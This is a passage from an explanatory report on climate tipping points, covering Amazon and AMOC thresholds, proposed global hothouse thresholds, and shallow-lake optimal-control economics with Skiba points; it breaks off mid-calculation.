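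In simulations by Georgievski and co-authors (2025), permafrost releases an average of 0.3 to 0.7 billion tons of carbon a year, compared with about 10 billion from burning fossil fuels. By 2300, the accumulated release reduces the total carbon that people can emit by 11 to 13% if they want to keep warming to 2 or 3 °C.

Two main feedbacks amplify forest loss in the Amazon. Trees return rainwater to the air, and it falls again on forest further inland, so losing trees in one place dries out another. Where the canopy opens, grasses spread and the ground dries, so fires become more likely and kill more trees. Deforestation drives both feedbacks even without warming.

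Abrams and colleagues cite modelling by Wunderling and co-authors that estimates the combined effect. Without deforestation, regional dieback begins at 3.7 to 4.0 °C. If people clear 22 to 28% of the forest, it begins at 1.5 to 1.9 °C. A straight line between the middles of these ranges gives a simple rule for the threshold T*, where D is the percentage of forest cleared:

T* = 3.85 − 0.086 · D

By this rule, clearing another 10% of the forest lowers the threshold by almost 0.9 °C. The true relationship is probably not linear, but a modeller who enters a fixed 3.5 °C for the Amazon is still making an assumption about land use as well as climate. Because clearing lowers the threshold, protecting the forest can prevent tipping at a temperature the world is likely to reach anyway.

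Other studies give very different numbers. Flores and co-authors (2024) estimated that 10 to 47% of the forest could face combined stresses beyond critical levels by 2050, and proposed limits of 1.5 °C of warming and 10% deforestation. In a simpler model by Hajdu and co-authors (2025), the threshold was 45 to 55% deforestation, together with the expected fall in rainfall. In a short simulation by Yoon and Hohenegger (2025) that represented individual storms, rainfall depended less on the forest than coarser models suggest. Nine of the twelve climate models that Melnikova and co-authors ran to 2300 showed some dieback, at 1.5 to 10.2 °C of warming. This disagreement is why confidence is low for the Amazon as a whole, although it is high for patches of forest.

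### The Atlantic circulation and its early-warning signals

The AMOC brings warm, salty surface water north. In winter, the water around Greenland and in the Nordic seas loses heat to the air, becomes denser and mixes to great depths, a process called deep convection. Dense water then flows south far below the surface. Convection in the subpolar gyre, a rotating current south of Greenland, can shut down while the rest of the AMOC continues.

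A weaker AMOC carries less salt north, so the northern water becomes fresher and lighter. Lighter water sinks less easily, which weakens the current further. Almost all researchers accept this salt feedback, but they disagree about how close the AMOC is to a point where the feedback would keep weakening it on its own.

Some researchers look for that point in the statistics of past fluctuations. The curve used earlier for an ice sheet, dx/dt = h + x − x³, shows how. Let x near −1 now stand for a strong AMOC. After a small disturbance, x returns to its resting state at a rate of 3x² − 1. That rate falls as the push h approaches its critical value of 0.385. With constant random shocks, slower recovery makes the fluctuations larger and makes each value more like the one before it:

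| Push h | Recovery rate | Correlation with the value one time unit earlier | Variance, relative to h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 3.8 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

This pattern is called critical slowing down, and a forecaster can also use it to estimate the date of tipping. Near the critical point, the square of the recovery rate falls almost in a straight line as the push grows. In the table, it falls from 4.0 at h = 0 to 1.7 at h = 0.2, and a line through those two points reaches zero at about h = 0.35. If the push grows steadily over time, the estimated tipping year is somewhat earlier than the true one.

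In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen applied a related method to about 150 years of sea surface temperatures from the subpolar North Atlantic. They estimated that the AMOC would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025 to 2095. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) cites this work and a 2021 study by Niklas Boers as evidence that the signals may appear in both temperature and salinity records.

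The estimated date of AMOC collapse depends on three assumptions: temperature in one patch of ocean tracks the strength of the AMOC, the statistical properties of the random shocks stay constant over 150 years, and the AMOC follows the simple curve long before it reaches the critical point. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025) challenges the third. In its conceptual model, convection can shut down in two regions in turn. The system follows the simple curve only very close to each tipping point, and before then different measurements give different trends. A forecaster therefore can't easily tell whether a partial or a full collapse is coming, or when.

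At a meeting in June 2026, 61 experts from 11 countries broadly agreed that statistical early-warning signals are not yet fit for use on the real AMOC, partly because of the risk of false alarms (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*). A range such as 2025 to 2095 therefore shouldn't go into an economic model as a measured hazard rate, though this doesn't show that the AMOC is safe.

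### Has the AMOC weakened yet?

Instruments have measured the AMOC directly for only about 20 years. At 26°N, the trend from 2005 to 2023 is slightly downward but not statistically significant. The experts at the workshop agreed that this record is too short to separate the effect of global warming from natural variation. They also agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the world warms. They disagreed most about whether it has weakened since 1850.

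Indirect evidence on whether the AMOC has weakened is conflicting. Some reconstructions show a decline of about 15% over the past 50 years, based partly on a patch of the North Atlantic that has not warmed with the rest of the ocean. A weaker AMOC would explain this, but winds, clouds and air pollution can also affect the patch. Terhaar and co-authors (2025) instead used the heat exchanged between the ocean and the air, and found no weakening in 60 years.

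Other researchers measure the feedback itself, in particular how the AMOC moves salt into or out of the Atlantic. Unlike the purely statistical signals, this measure has a physical basis. Van Westen and co-authors (2024) found that by this measure the AMOC has become less stable over the past 40 years. However, they applied it to reanalyses, which combine observations with a model, so model errors can affect the trend.

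### Models in which the AMOC weakens but persists

Baker and co-authors (2025) examined how the latest generation of climate models (CMIP6) responds to extreme greenhouse gas levels and large additions of fresh water. The AMOC weakened but didn't stop. Strong winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up, and surface water had to sink elsewhere to replace it. In these models, some of it still sank in the Atlantic.

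Abrams and colleagues object that the simulations are fairly short, so the weak circulation may weaken further. They also object that in several of the simulations, the remaining flow is about as strong as the flow left after a collapse in longer simulations. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the definition of collapse should include a circulation that still moves some water but no longer warms Europe.

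### Models in which the AMOC shuts down after 2100

Longer simulations give a bleaker picture. In 2025, Drijfhout and co-authors examined CMIP6 simulations that continue to 2300. The deep part of the AMOC disappeared in every model with the highest emissions, and in at least one model for every emissions scenario, including the low ones. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, describe how it happens:

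1. Warmer air takes less heat from the northern ocean in winter, so the surface water doesn't become dense enough to mix deeply. In the convection regions, the change in heat is at least ten times as important as the change in fresh water, even including meltwater from Greenland.
2. Less dense water reaches the western edge of the deep Atlantic. This reduces the pressure difference between east and west that drives the deep current south.
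3. As the deep current slows, less warm, salty water flows north at the surface, and the northern ocean becomes fresher.
4. With less mixing, fresh water stays at the top instead of blending with the saltier water below, which makes mixing harder still.
5. The atmosphere carries more heat north to make up for the weaker ocean current, so the ocean loses even less heat.

Deep mixing is lost first, with the late-winter mixed layer shrinking from about 1,000 metres to less than 200 metres within 20 to 30 years. The deep circulation takes roughly another 50 years to respond, because the remaining dense water at the western edge takes that long to erode. The circulation's full shutdown takes 50 to 100 years. It requires mixing to stop everywhere, including in the Nordic seas, because a weaker deep circulation can continue if mixing survives in one region.

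After the shutdown, a shallow current remains, but it no longer carries heat to the far north, so the effect on Europe's climate is the same as if the whole AMOC had stopped. This weak state can last for many centuries, but nobody yet knows whether it is stable or would eventually recover. The shutdown therefore might not meet a strict definition of tipping, although an economic model with a horizon of 200 or 300 years could treat it as permanent.

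Global Tipping Points reports that in many of these models, deep winter mixing collapses before 2050, decades before the AMOC reaches its weakest state. A planner who watched only the AMOC's strength could therefore miss the point at which its decline became self-sustaining.

### Are the models too stable or too unstable?

For years, researchers suspected that climate models made the AMOC too stable, partly because the models on average get the movement of salt wrong in a way that weakens the feedback. If the models do make it too stable, the real AMOC could tip at a lower temperature than in the models.

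Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks consider the opposite possibility but don't argue that it is likely. Observations show no significant decline in the AMOC. Some CMIP6 models also warm too much for a given amount of carbon dioxide and respond too strongly to cleaner air, so they may force the ocean too strongly. Their grids are too coarse to resolve eddies, the swirling currents tens of kilometres wide that move heat and salt around the convection regions. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks propose comparing the models that collapse with those that don't, and comparing both groups with finer models and observations, at each step in the sequence.

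Van Westen and co-authors found that the AMOC can still collapse when they add fresh water to an ocean model with a grid fine enough to simulate eddies, so eddies alone don't prevent collapse. But such experiments often add fresh water in unrealistic amounts and places, and MacGilchrist and colleagues warn that added fresh water weakens the AMOC differently from warming. They recommend studying tipping with rising carbon dioxide instead. The long simulations analysed by Drijfhout and co-authors do this, so they are better evidence about the future than the older freshwater experiments, despite their coarse grids.

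### A threshold that depends on the speed of warming

The table's central estimate of 4 °C for the AMOC may be out of date. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) reports that in CMIP6 models, collapse starts at around 2.5 °C if the world warms at the projected rate, and that this could happen around 2060. The estimate comes from an indicator of how heat and fresh water change the density of the surface ocean. In a separate search of CMIP6 simulations, Angevaare and Drijfhout found abrupt AMOC shifts in nine models, at 1.1 to 3.9 °C. Abrams and colleagues keep the range of 1.4 to 8.0 °C, but also list the AMOC among the elements that probably have a tipping point around 2 °C.

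The speed of warming could explain some of the disagreement. If the world warms slowly, the AMOC may have time to adjust to a weaker but stable state. Rapid warming may change the surface faster than the deep ocean can follow, and the AMOC can then collapse at a temperature it would otherwise have withstood. Warming from 1.5 °C today to 2.5 °C in 2060 would average 0.29 °C per decade, which is within the projected range of 0.27 to 0.36 °C per decade, so the speed may matter at realistic rates.

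If the AMOC's threshold depends on how fast the planet warms, slowing the warming reduces the risk of tipping even when peak warming stays the same. None of the economic models described so far can represent this. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the speed of warming has no effect on the risk, and in DSICE slower warming is riskier.

Current evidence for a weaker AMOC this century is stronger than the evidence for any particular date or temperature of collapse. The long simulations make a shutdown after 2100 plausible with high emissions. With low emissions, the AMOC shuts down in only some models, and experts at the 2026 workshop disagreed about whether realistic warming can tip it at all.

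### Monsoons and candidates now in doubt

Early lists of tipping elements included the Indian monsoon, because air pollution blocks sunlight, which might weaken the winds that bring the rain. Later studies cast doubt on an abrupt shift. Terpstra and co-authors found one in only one of 57 models, and it didn't last. Abrams and colleagues rate the Indian, South American and East Asian monsoons as uncertain and give no thresholds for them. The West African monsoon has somewhat better support, because the Sahara was much greener several thousand years ago and plants may have helped to sustain the rain. A collapse of the AMOC could also push the tropical rain belt south, which would change the monsoon abruptly even without a threshold of its own.

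Abrams and colleagues have high confidence that Arctic summer sea ice isn't a tipping element, even though it is disappearing quickly. Dark water absorbs more sunlight than ice, which amplifies the loss, but in winter open water loses heat rapidly and thin ice grows back faster than thick ice, which limits this feedback. The area of summer ice therefore falls roughly in line with warming and would recover if the world cooled. The first ice-free day could still come before 2030. It is less certain whether winter ice is a tipping element, because enough warming might stop it from forming at all.

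This affects DSICE, because Arctic summer sea ice was one of the eight elements used to set its hazard rate. Losing the ice still causes damage and extra warming, but a smooth term would represent this better than a random, irreversible event would.

Methane hydrates are another candidate that has lost support. These ice-like solids trap methane in the seabed and under some permafrost, and stay solid only when cold or under high pressure. They hold a very large amount of carbon, so a sudden release would be catastrophic. But heat moves slowly through sediment. The time it needs grows with the square of the depth:

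time ≈ depth² / diffusivity

With a typical thermal diffusivity of 4 × 10⁻⁷ square metres per second, warming at the seabed takes about 8 years to reach 10 metres into the sediment and about 800 years to reach 100 metres. Melting hydrate absorbs heat, which slows the warming further. Microbes in the sediment and seawater consume much of the methane that does escape before it reaches the air. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it very unlikely that hydrates would noticeably change the course of emissions this century.

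Hydrates may still add carbon over thousands of years, especially from shallow seas and the edges of continental shelves, but the evidence is against a sudden burst. Lemoine and Traeger modelled an immediate jump in climate sensitivity partly to represent methane from the seabed, so this evidence also weakens one justification for that jump.

Abrams and colleagues also doubt that El Niño, the jet stream or large-scale tropical circulation has a tipping point. El Niño events may become more extreme, but there is no evidence that El Niño would become permanent. Whether the global climate could switch to a much hotter state is a separate question that doesn't depend on any one of these elements.

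### Turning the ranges into model inputs

A modeller using these estimates needs several thresholds, each with its own distribution. A simple choice, as in PAGE, is a triangular distribution that peaks at the central estimate and falls to zero at the ends of the range. The table below gives the resulting probability that each threshold lies below a given level of warming.

| Element | Below 1.5 °C | Below 2 °C | Below 3 °C |
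|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 27% | 60% | 97% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 25% | 67% | 100% |
| Subpolar gyre | 8% | 40% | 88% |
| East Antarctic marine basins | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Amazon rainforest | 0 | 3% | 25% |
| AMOC | under 1% | 2% | 15% |
| Expected number of the six | 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

These are not probabilities of collapse by 2100. Greenland could cross its threshold this century and still have most of its ice in 3000, and a short overshoot might not tip it. Abrams and colleagues ran a similar calculation with a longer list that includes corals, permafrost, mountain glaciers and northern forests. It is about as likely as not that three elements tip if warming settles at 1.5 °C, and that five tip at 2 °C. At 3 °C, eight are likely to tip.

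The shape of the distribution has little effect on the expected number of elements with thresholds below 2 °C, but a large effect on the probability for some elements. If every temperature in the range is equally likely, the expected number falls only from 1.7 to 1.5, but the AMOC's probability rises from 2% to 9%. Keeping the triangular shape but moving the AMOC's central estimate from 4 to 2.5 °C raises its probability from 2% to 5%. When an element's range is as wide as the AMOC's, its estimated probability depends as much on the modeller's choices as on the evidence.

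When confidence in a tipping element is medium or low, the modeller must also choose a probability that it has no threshold at all. For example, a 30% chance that the AMOC can't tip would lower its probability of tipping at 3 °C from 15% to about 10%. The confidence ratings don't include such probabilities, so the 30% is an assumption that others should be able to change.

Modellers who use only one threshold also have to specify which event it represents. If the six thresholds are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one lies below 1.5 °C and about a 92% chance that at least one lies below 2 °C, but less than a 1% chance that all six lie below 3 °C. A threshold for the first tipping event should therefore be near 1.5 °C, while one for AMOC collapse should be much higher and have a far wider range.

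## Whether the carbon stock has a single global threshold

Some scientists propose a single threshold for the whole planet, in addition to those for separate elements. Past it, warming would continue on its own even if emissions fell. This can't happen in DICE, because every carbon reservoir shrinks once people stop emitting. The main proposals use different quantities for the threshold, and only the low-cloud threshold is a level of carbon in the air.

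| Proposal | Threshold | Where the world is now |
|---|---|---|
| Hothouse Earth | About 2 °C of warming | About 1.4 °C |
| Darkening ice and dying vegetation | 21.5 to 31.5 billion tons of carbon emitted per year | 11.6 billion in 2022 |
| Disruption of the ocean's carbon cycle | About 310 billion tons of carbon added to the ocean | Roughly 185 billion |
| Loss of low clouds | About 1,200 ppm of carbon dioxide | 422.5 ppm in 2024 |

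### The hothouse Earth proposal

Steffen, Rockström and colleagues (2018), in *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene*, suggested that warming of about 2 °C could tip the most sensitive elements, such as the Greenland ice sheet. These would add some warming, which could tip further elements in a cascade and put the planet on a "Hothouse Earth" pathway, where people could no longer stabilise it at an intermediate temperature. The alternative, "Stabilized Earth", keeps warming below 2 °C, but only as long as people actively manage emissions, forests and other carbon sinks.

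Steffen and colleagues chose 2 °C as a deliberately cautious value after looking at the estimated thresholds of individual tipping elements and considering how one might affect another. They did not derive it from a model of the whole process, and they called for quantitative modelling to test whether the planetary threshold exists.

Ripple, Wolf and colleagues restated the proposal in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* in February 2026. They distinguish a hothouse trajectory, on which feedbacks commit the planet to much higher temperatures, from a hothouse state, the extreme heat and high seas that might follow in the far future. They estimate that the world is now warming by about 0.31 °C per decade, so another half a degree would take about 16 years. They write that "Science doesn't have a precise answer" on whether the world is already at risk of triggering the trajectory. They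 argue for precaution and don't claim to have located the threshold.

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) describes a nearly straight-line relationship between cumulative carbon dioxide emissions and warming. Each additional 1,000 billion tons of carbon dioxide, about 24 years of emissions at the 2022 rate, is likely to add 0.27 to 0.63 °C. A global threshold would bend this line sharply upward. The IPCC's *Technical Summary* finds only limited evidence of abrupt change in global indicators, though it doesn't rule out abrupt changes in particular regions.

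The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models behind it represent permafrost thaw and forest dieback poorly. The IPCC's full assessment also cites studies in which feedbacks change on a global scale "across relatively narrow temperature changes". The IPCC therefore considers a planetary threshold possible but finds no sign of one in projections for this century.

### Why extra carbon need not mean runaway warming

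If emissions alone would cause warming of T₀, and each degree of warming leads to a further g degrees (the loop gain), the total is

T = T₀ + g·T₀ + g²·T₀ + … = T₀ / (1 − g)

This sum is finite whenever g is below 1. Steffen and colleagues estimated how much warming five carbon feedbacks would add by 2100 in a world about 2 °C warmer: permafrost thaw, weaker land and ocean sinks, faster bacterial respiration in the ocean, Amazon dieback, and northern forest dieback. Dividing their estimates by 2 °C gives the gain.

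| Estimate | Warming added by the first 2 °C | Gain | Total warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.24 °C | 0.12 | 2.3 °C |
| Central | 0.47 °C | 0.24 | 2.6 °C |
| High | 0.66 °C | 0.33 | 3.0 °C |
| Needed for runaway warming | 2 °C | 1 | No limit |

Warming would sustain itself only if the feedbacks were about four times as strong as the central estimate, or three times as strong as the high one. More than half of the central estimate comes from weaker sinks, which standard climate models already represent well. Without that contribution, the central estimate of the gain is 0.11.

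These estimates stop at 2100, and slower feedbacks would add more. Ripple and colleagues cite a long-term sensitivity of about 8 °C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, once ice sheets and vegetation have fully adjusted. Compared with the usual 3 °C, this implies a gain of about 0.63 from the slow feedbacks. At this higher sensitivity, the world would warm by nearly 5 °C if carbon dioxide stayed at its 2024 level for thousands of years, compared with 1.8 °C at the usual sensitivity. The world could therefore become very hot even if no threshold exists, and in that case lowering the carbon stock would still lower the final temperature.

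Tipping can push the gain above 1 over a short stretch of temperature. If the last 0.01 °C before the Amazon's threshold led to 0.2 °C of extra warming, the gain over that stretch would be 20. But the forest can lose its carbon only once, so warming would continue on its own only if another element's threshold lay within the next 0.2 °C and that element also added enough warming to reach the following threshold. If the thresholds were half a degree apart, the Amazon's extra warming would not reach the next one.

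In *Climate Tipping Points*, Deutloff (2023) tested this idea with a simple climate model joined to a model of permafrost and the Amazon, the two elements that could release the most carbon. Repeated runs with different thresholds, timescales and carbon releases gave the range of possible outcomes up to 2500. With very high emissions, the two elements add 0.4 °C of warming in 2100 (range 0.09 to 1.1 °C). The effect then shrinks, because much of the extra warming comes from methane, which breaks down in the air within decades. The long-term effect is largest with medium emissions, at 0.16 °C in 2500 (range 0.03 to 0.91 °C).

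With medium emissions, warming reaches about 3.3 °C by 2300 in the projections that Ripple and colleagues use. If it stays near that level, an extra 0.16 °C implies a gain of about 0.05, and the top of Deutloff's range implies only about 0.22. The 2025 journal version of the study, by Deutloff, Hermann Held and Timothy Lenton, calls the amplification modest in its title. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* gives a much larger figure, 3 to 4 °C of additional global warming from the collapse of the Amazon alone, and attributes it to the 2008 survey by Lenton and co-authors. But in that survey, 3 to 4 °C was the warming at which dieback might begin.

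A modest amplification can still matter for policy. In Deutloff's lowest-emission scenario, carbon from the two elements raises the chance of exceeding 2 °C in 2100 from about 10% to 13.5%. Across all scenarios, the year in which other elements become more likely than not to tip comes nine years earlier on average. But Deutloff found no cascades triggered by this carbon.

### A model with a second, much hotter state

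*A stable hothouse triggered by a tipping mechanism* (Chavez, Rombouts and Ghil, 2026) proposes a specific way for the whole planet to tip. Its model tracks global temperature, carbon in the air and the upper ocean, and the condition of land vegetation. In one of the model's two main feedbacks, algae spread over melting ice and snow on land and darken the surface, which then absorbs more sunlight. In the other, heat kills vegetation, so the land takes up less carbon.

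The temperature equation is

c · dT/dt = Q₀ · [1 − p·α_L(T) − (1 − p)·α_O(T)] − κ·(T − 154) + a · ln(C_A/C₀)

Here Q₀ is incoming sunlight, 342.5 watts per square metre, and c is the heat capacity. Land covers a share p = 0.29 of the planet, and α_L and α_O are the shares of sunlight that land and ocean areas reflect. The κ term is heat lost to space, and the last term is the greenhouse effect of atmospheric carbon C_A. Land reflectivity α_L falls from 0.40 to 0.35 as the global average temperature rises from 290 to 294 K, which is 3.5 to 7.5 °C above the pre-industrial level.

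The second state comes from an extra feedback between 290 and 294 K. Each degree of warming sends an extra 1.74 watts per square metre to space, while lower reflectivity over the ocean returns about 0.76 watts. This is a gain of 0.44, and because it is below 1, warming is normally stable. Between 290 and 294 K, the darkening land returns about 1.1 watts more. This raises the gain to about 1.07, so warming sustains itself until the ice can't get any darker. The planet then settles roughly 10 °C above the pre-industrial level.

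The threshold in this model is a sustained rate of emissions. With healthy vegetation, today's climate state disappears when emissions exceed 31.5 billion tons of carbon a year. With 30% degradation, the threshold falls to 21.5 billion. Emissions in 2022 were 11.6 billion, so they would have to nearly triple to reach the first threshold or roughly double to reach the second. Chavez and colleagues put current degradation at 9%, between these two cases. Of the four emission scenarios they tried, only the highest, in which emissions exceed 28 billion tons a year by 2085, led to the hothouse.

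The main objection is that Chavez and colleagues may overstate how much algae darken snow and ice. If the darkening were a fifth weaker, the gain from reflectivity would be 0.94, and the jump would also require feedback from the carbon cycle. They reset every cell covered by ice or snow in a climate model's output to the reflectivity of a surface full of algae. Real algae need meltwater and time to grow, so they may darken much less of the snow. The resulting feedback is also at the top of the range of 0.3 to 1.1 watts per degree that Mark Flanner and co-authors estimated in 2011 for all northern snow and ice, including sea ice.

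Chavez and colleagues point out that their model reproduces temperatures since 1880 better than most of 42 large climate models do. This supports its account of ordinary warming, but the darkening begins only at 3.5 °C, so it can't be tested against the historical record.

They also varied the parameters one at a time, mostly by 20%, or by 4 °C for temperatures. Two stable states persisted for 37 of the 39 parameters. The two exceptions were the upper and lower limits of the land's reflectivity, which set the strength of the darkening. They counted the model as having two stable states if both appeared at any emission rate up to 70 billion tons a year, six times the present rate. The test therefore shows that the second state is a robust feature of the equations, given the assumed darkening, but not that the threshold is near.

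### Whether the hot state survives without emissions

If emissions stop, the result depends on what happens to the vegetation. With vegetation held fixed, whether healthy or 30% degraded, the hothouse state exists only while emissions stay above 16.5 billion tons a year, which is more than today's emissions. Below that rate, the model returns to a climate like today's, so the hothouse state is reversible in these runs. At zero emissions with healthy vegetation, there is only one stable state.

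Chavez and colleagues nevertheless write that a return would probably require large-scale carbon removal, with emissions well below zero. This makes sense if vegetation continues to degrade, as it would at hothouse temperatures. Setting degradation to 100% in their published equations gives a steady state almost 10 °C above the pre-industrial level, even with no emissions. In that state, plants take up about 87 billion tons of carbon a year, the land releases about 89 billion, and the ocean absorbs the difference.

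But that steady state depends on a simplification. The model calculates the land's yearly release of carbon, R, from temperature alone:

R = 60 · 1.5^(ΔT/10)

where ΔT is warming since pre-industrial times. Nothing in this equation keeps track of how much carbon the soil has left, so the land can lose 2 billion tons a year for ever. In reality, the release would fall as the soil ran down, and the atmosphere would eventually lose carbon to the ocean. The hot state might last for centuries after emissions stopped, but this model can't show that it would be permanent.

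More detailed models don't settle whether the carbon stock has a single global threshold. Chavez and colleagues cite two simulations. In one, by Popp and co-authors, a planet covered entirely by ocean jumped to a state about 40 °C hotter. In the other, by Eisenman and Armour, the climate reached a hothouse state at 16 times today's carbon dioxide, but smoothly, without a tipping point.

### A critical addition of carbon to the ocean

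In a 2017 study, Daniel Rothman, a geophysicist at MIT, looked for a threshold in the geological record of 31 disturbances of the carbon cycle over the past 540 million years. He found that four of the five great mass extinctions coincided with carbon changes above a critical rate. For changes that take less than about 10,000 years, the total amount of carbon matters rather than the rate. Rothman put the modern critical amount at about 310 billion tons added to the ocean, plus or minus 155 billion.

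In 2019, Rothman proposed a feedback that could produce a single global threshold in the carbon stock. Carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic, so some plankton have more trouble building shells. These shells weigh down dead organic matter and help it sink. With fewer shells, more carbon stays near the surface and makes the water even more acidic.

The ocean has absorbed roughly 185 billion tons of carbon since 1850 and now takes up about 3 billion a year. At that rate, it would reach Rothman's central estimate of the threshold in about 40 years. It has already passed the lower end of his range, 155 billion tons, and would take more than 90 years to reach the upper end, 465 billion. Of the other proposed thresholds, only that of Steffen and colleagues is closer.

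However, Rothman had to extrapolate from events that mostly lasted many thousands of years to one that will last a century or two. The amount of carbon in the ancient events is also uncertain, because researchers infer it from the ratio of carbon isotopes in rocks, which depends on the carbon's source. Even if the threshold is real, crossing it would start a disruption of ocean chemistry and marine life that unfolds over about 10,000 years. Rothman's results don't imply that the planet would then keep warming by itself, so they don't justify using 310 billion tons as the trigger for a hothouse in a model.

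### The loss of low clouds

Low, flat sheets of cloud called stratocumulus cover about a fifth of the tropical and subtropical ocean and reflect a lot of sunlight. They persist because their tops lose heat to space. The cooled air sinks, and moist air rises from the sea surface to replace it. More carbon dioxide and water vapour above the clouds trap some of that heat. Global climate models can't resolve these air motions, so Tapio Schneider and co-authors (2019) simulated a small patch of cloud in fine detail.

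The cloud sheet broke up when carbon dioxide exceeded about 1,200 ppm. Schneider and co-authors estimated that the breakup would warm the planet by about 8 °C, in addition to the warming from the carbon dioxide itself. The warmer sea then evaporates more water, which helps keep the clouds from re-forming. They therefore show hysteresis on a global scale, returning only after carbon dioxide falls well below 1,200 ppm.

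At 1,200 ppm, the air would hold about 2,550 billion tons of carbon, compared with about 900 billion today. If carbon dioxide continues to rise by 3 ppm a year, it will reach that level in about 260 years, though in the highest-emission scenarios it gets close by 2100.

The main objection is that the model uses one small patch to represent all subtropical clouds and only crudely represents how the rest of the atmosphere responds. For example, warming will probably weaken the large-scale sinking of air over these regions, which would let the clouds survive at higher CO2 concentrations. The mechanism is physically plausible, but the 1,200 ppm threshold is uncertain.

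Because carbon dioxide affects these clouds directly, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight doesn't fully protect them. In a 2020 study, Schneider and co-authors found that the clouds could still break up above about 1,700 ppm under solar geoengineering, and that the breakup would cause about 5 °C of warming. Heutel and colleagues' insurance rule, which lets carbon accumulate while geoengineering holds down the temperature, leaves out this risk. Without geoengineering, a cloud threshold at 1,200 ppm would matter little to a planner like Lemoine and Traeger's, whose best path peaks at 637 ppm even with no risk of tipping.

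## How the best policy changes with the location of the threshold

A threshold far above the planned path has no effect on policy. As it gets closer, the planner has more reason to cut emissions and stop short of it. But if the threshold is very close, stopping short may cost more than the loss it prevents, and the best policy is then to cross it and prepare for the consequences.

### Stopping just short of a known threshold

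Economists have worked out this choice in most detail for a shallow lake. Rain washes fertiliser from nearby farms into the water, which feeds algae. At first the lake stays clear. Once the algae block enough light, the water plants die, the mud loses its cover, and the lake turns murky and tends to stay that way. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, treat the lake as a metaphor for many ecological problems. Its standard equation is

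ds/dt = a − b·s + s²/(1 + s²)

Here s is the stock of phosphorus in the water, a is the yearly inflow from farms, and b is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus. The last term represents the feedbacks, which grow quickly as s approaches 1. The planner chooses a at every moment to maximise the discounted sum of

ln(a) − c·s²

The first term is the benefit of farming, and the second is the harm from dirty water, with a weight c.

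With b = 0.6, a clear lake flips to the murky state when a constant inflow exceeds 0.1021, and it becomes clear again only if the inflow falls below 0.0898. If c = 1, Mäler and colleagues find that the best constant inflow is about 0.1, only 2% below the threshold for the flip. If c is 0.36 or less, the benefit of farming outweighs the harm, and the best inflow is above that threshold.

A planner who knows where the threshold is leaves almost no safety margin. Wagener (2009), in *Shallow Lake Economics Run Deep*, warns that this is dangerous in practice, because a small random shock or a slight error in the model could push the lake past the threshold.

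### The starting stock that divides the two policies

When the planner can change the inflow over time, the best policy can also depend on how dirty the lake is at the start. Wagener gives an example with b = 0.55, c = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year. If the stock starts below 0.83, the planner cuts the inflow sharply and brings the lake to a clear state, with a stock of about 0.35. If it starts above 0.83, cleaning up would take too long, so the planner lets the lake settle in a murky state at about 1.76. At 0.83, both policies give the same welfare. Economists call this starting level a Skiba point, after Skiba's 1978 paper on economic growth.

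The best policy jumps at the Skiba point. Solving Wagener's equations gives a best inflow of about 0.02 just below it and 0.14 just above it. The best tax on phosphorus equals the harm from one more unit, which in this model is 1/a, where a is the inflow, so the tax falls by about 85% as the starting stock passes the Skiba point. *On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake* (2023) describes the same feature as a point where welfare has no well-defined slope.

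To see how the threshold's location affects the Skiba point, replace the feedback term with s²/(m² + s²). The feedback then reaches half its full strength at a stock of m, so raising m moves the threshold up and leaves everything else the same. With Wagener's other values, the results are:

| m | Constant inflow that flips a clear lake | Stock at the flip | Skiba point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.074 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
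| 1.00 | 0.083 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 1.05 | 0.093 | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| 1.10 | 0.104 | 0.46 | None |

Raising m by 5% moves the Skiba point from 0.83 to 1.09, so lakes that start with a stock between those values become worth cleaning. Raising m by 10% removes the Skiba point, and cleaning is the best policy however dirty the lake is. Lowering m by 5% makes fewer lakes worth cleaning. For example, a lake that starts with a stock of 0.75 is worth cleaning when m is 1 but not when m is 0.95. For such a lake, a small error in the threshold's location leads the planner to the wrong long-run state.

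A Skiba point can exist even if the lake itself has no abrupt flip. When b is about 0.65 or more, a slow rise in the inflow produces only a gradual rise in the stock. But Graß (2015), in *From 0D to 1D spatial models using OCMat*, finds a Skiba point at b = 0.65, with the same c and discount rate as Wagener. At b = 0.75 there is no Skiba point, and the best policy leads to the same state from every starting stock.

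Recent work adds a second, slower stock, the phosphorus in the mud. Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2025), in *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources*, describe a result that Dieter Grass and co-authors published in 2017, and reproduce the planner's solution with a new numerical method. If the mud starts with a lot of phosphorus, the planner can be indifferent between cleaning the water at once and leaving the lake murky while the mud slowly loses phosphorus, then cleaning it later. Both paths end in the same clear lake. This is called a weak Skiba point, because the starting stocks determine only the timing of the lake's recovery. With a lower weight on the harm, the ordinary Skiba point returns, and with a lower weight still, the murky state is best from every starting point.

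### When a close threshold is worth avoiding

A simple example shows when the planner should stop trying to avoid the threshold. Suppose that without a threshold, the best policy lets warming peak at 3 °C. Holding the peak at a lower temperature P costs 4·(3 − P)² percent of output, and crossing the threshold costs 5 percent of output. The planner fixes the peak in advance and doesn't revise it.

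If the threshold is known to be at T*, avoiding it is worthwhile when

4·(3 − T*)² < 5

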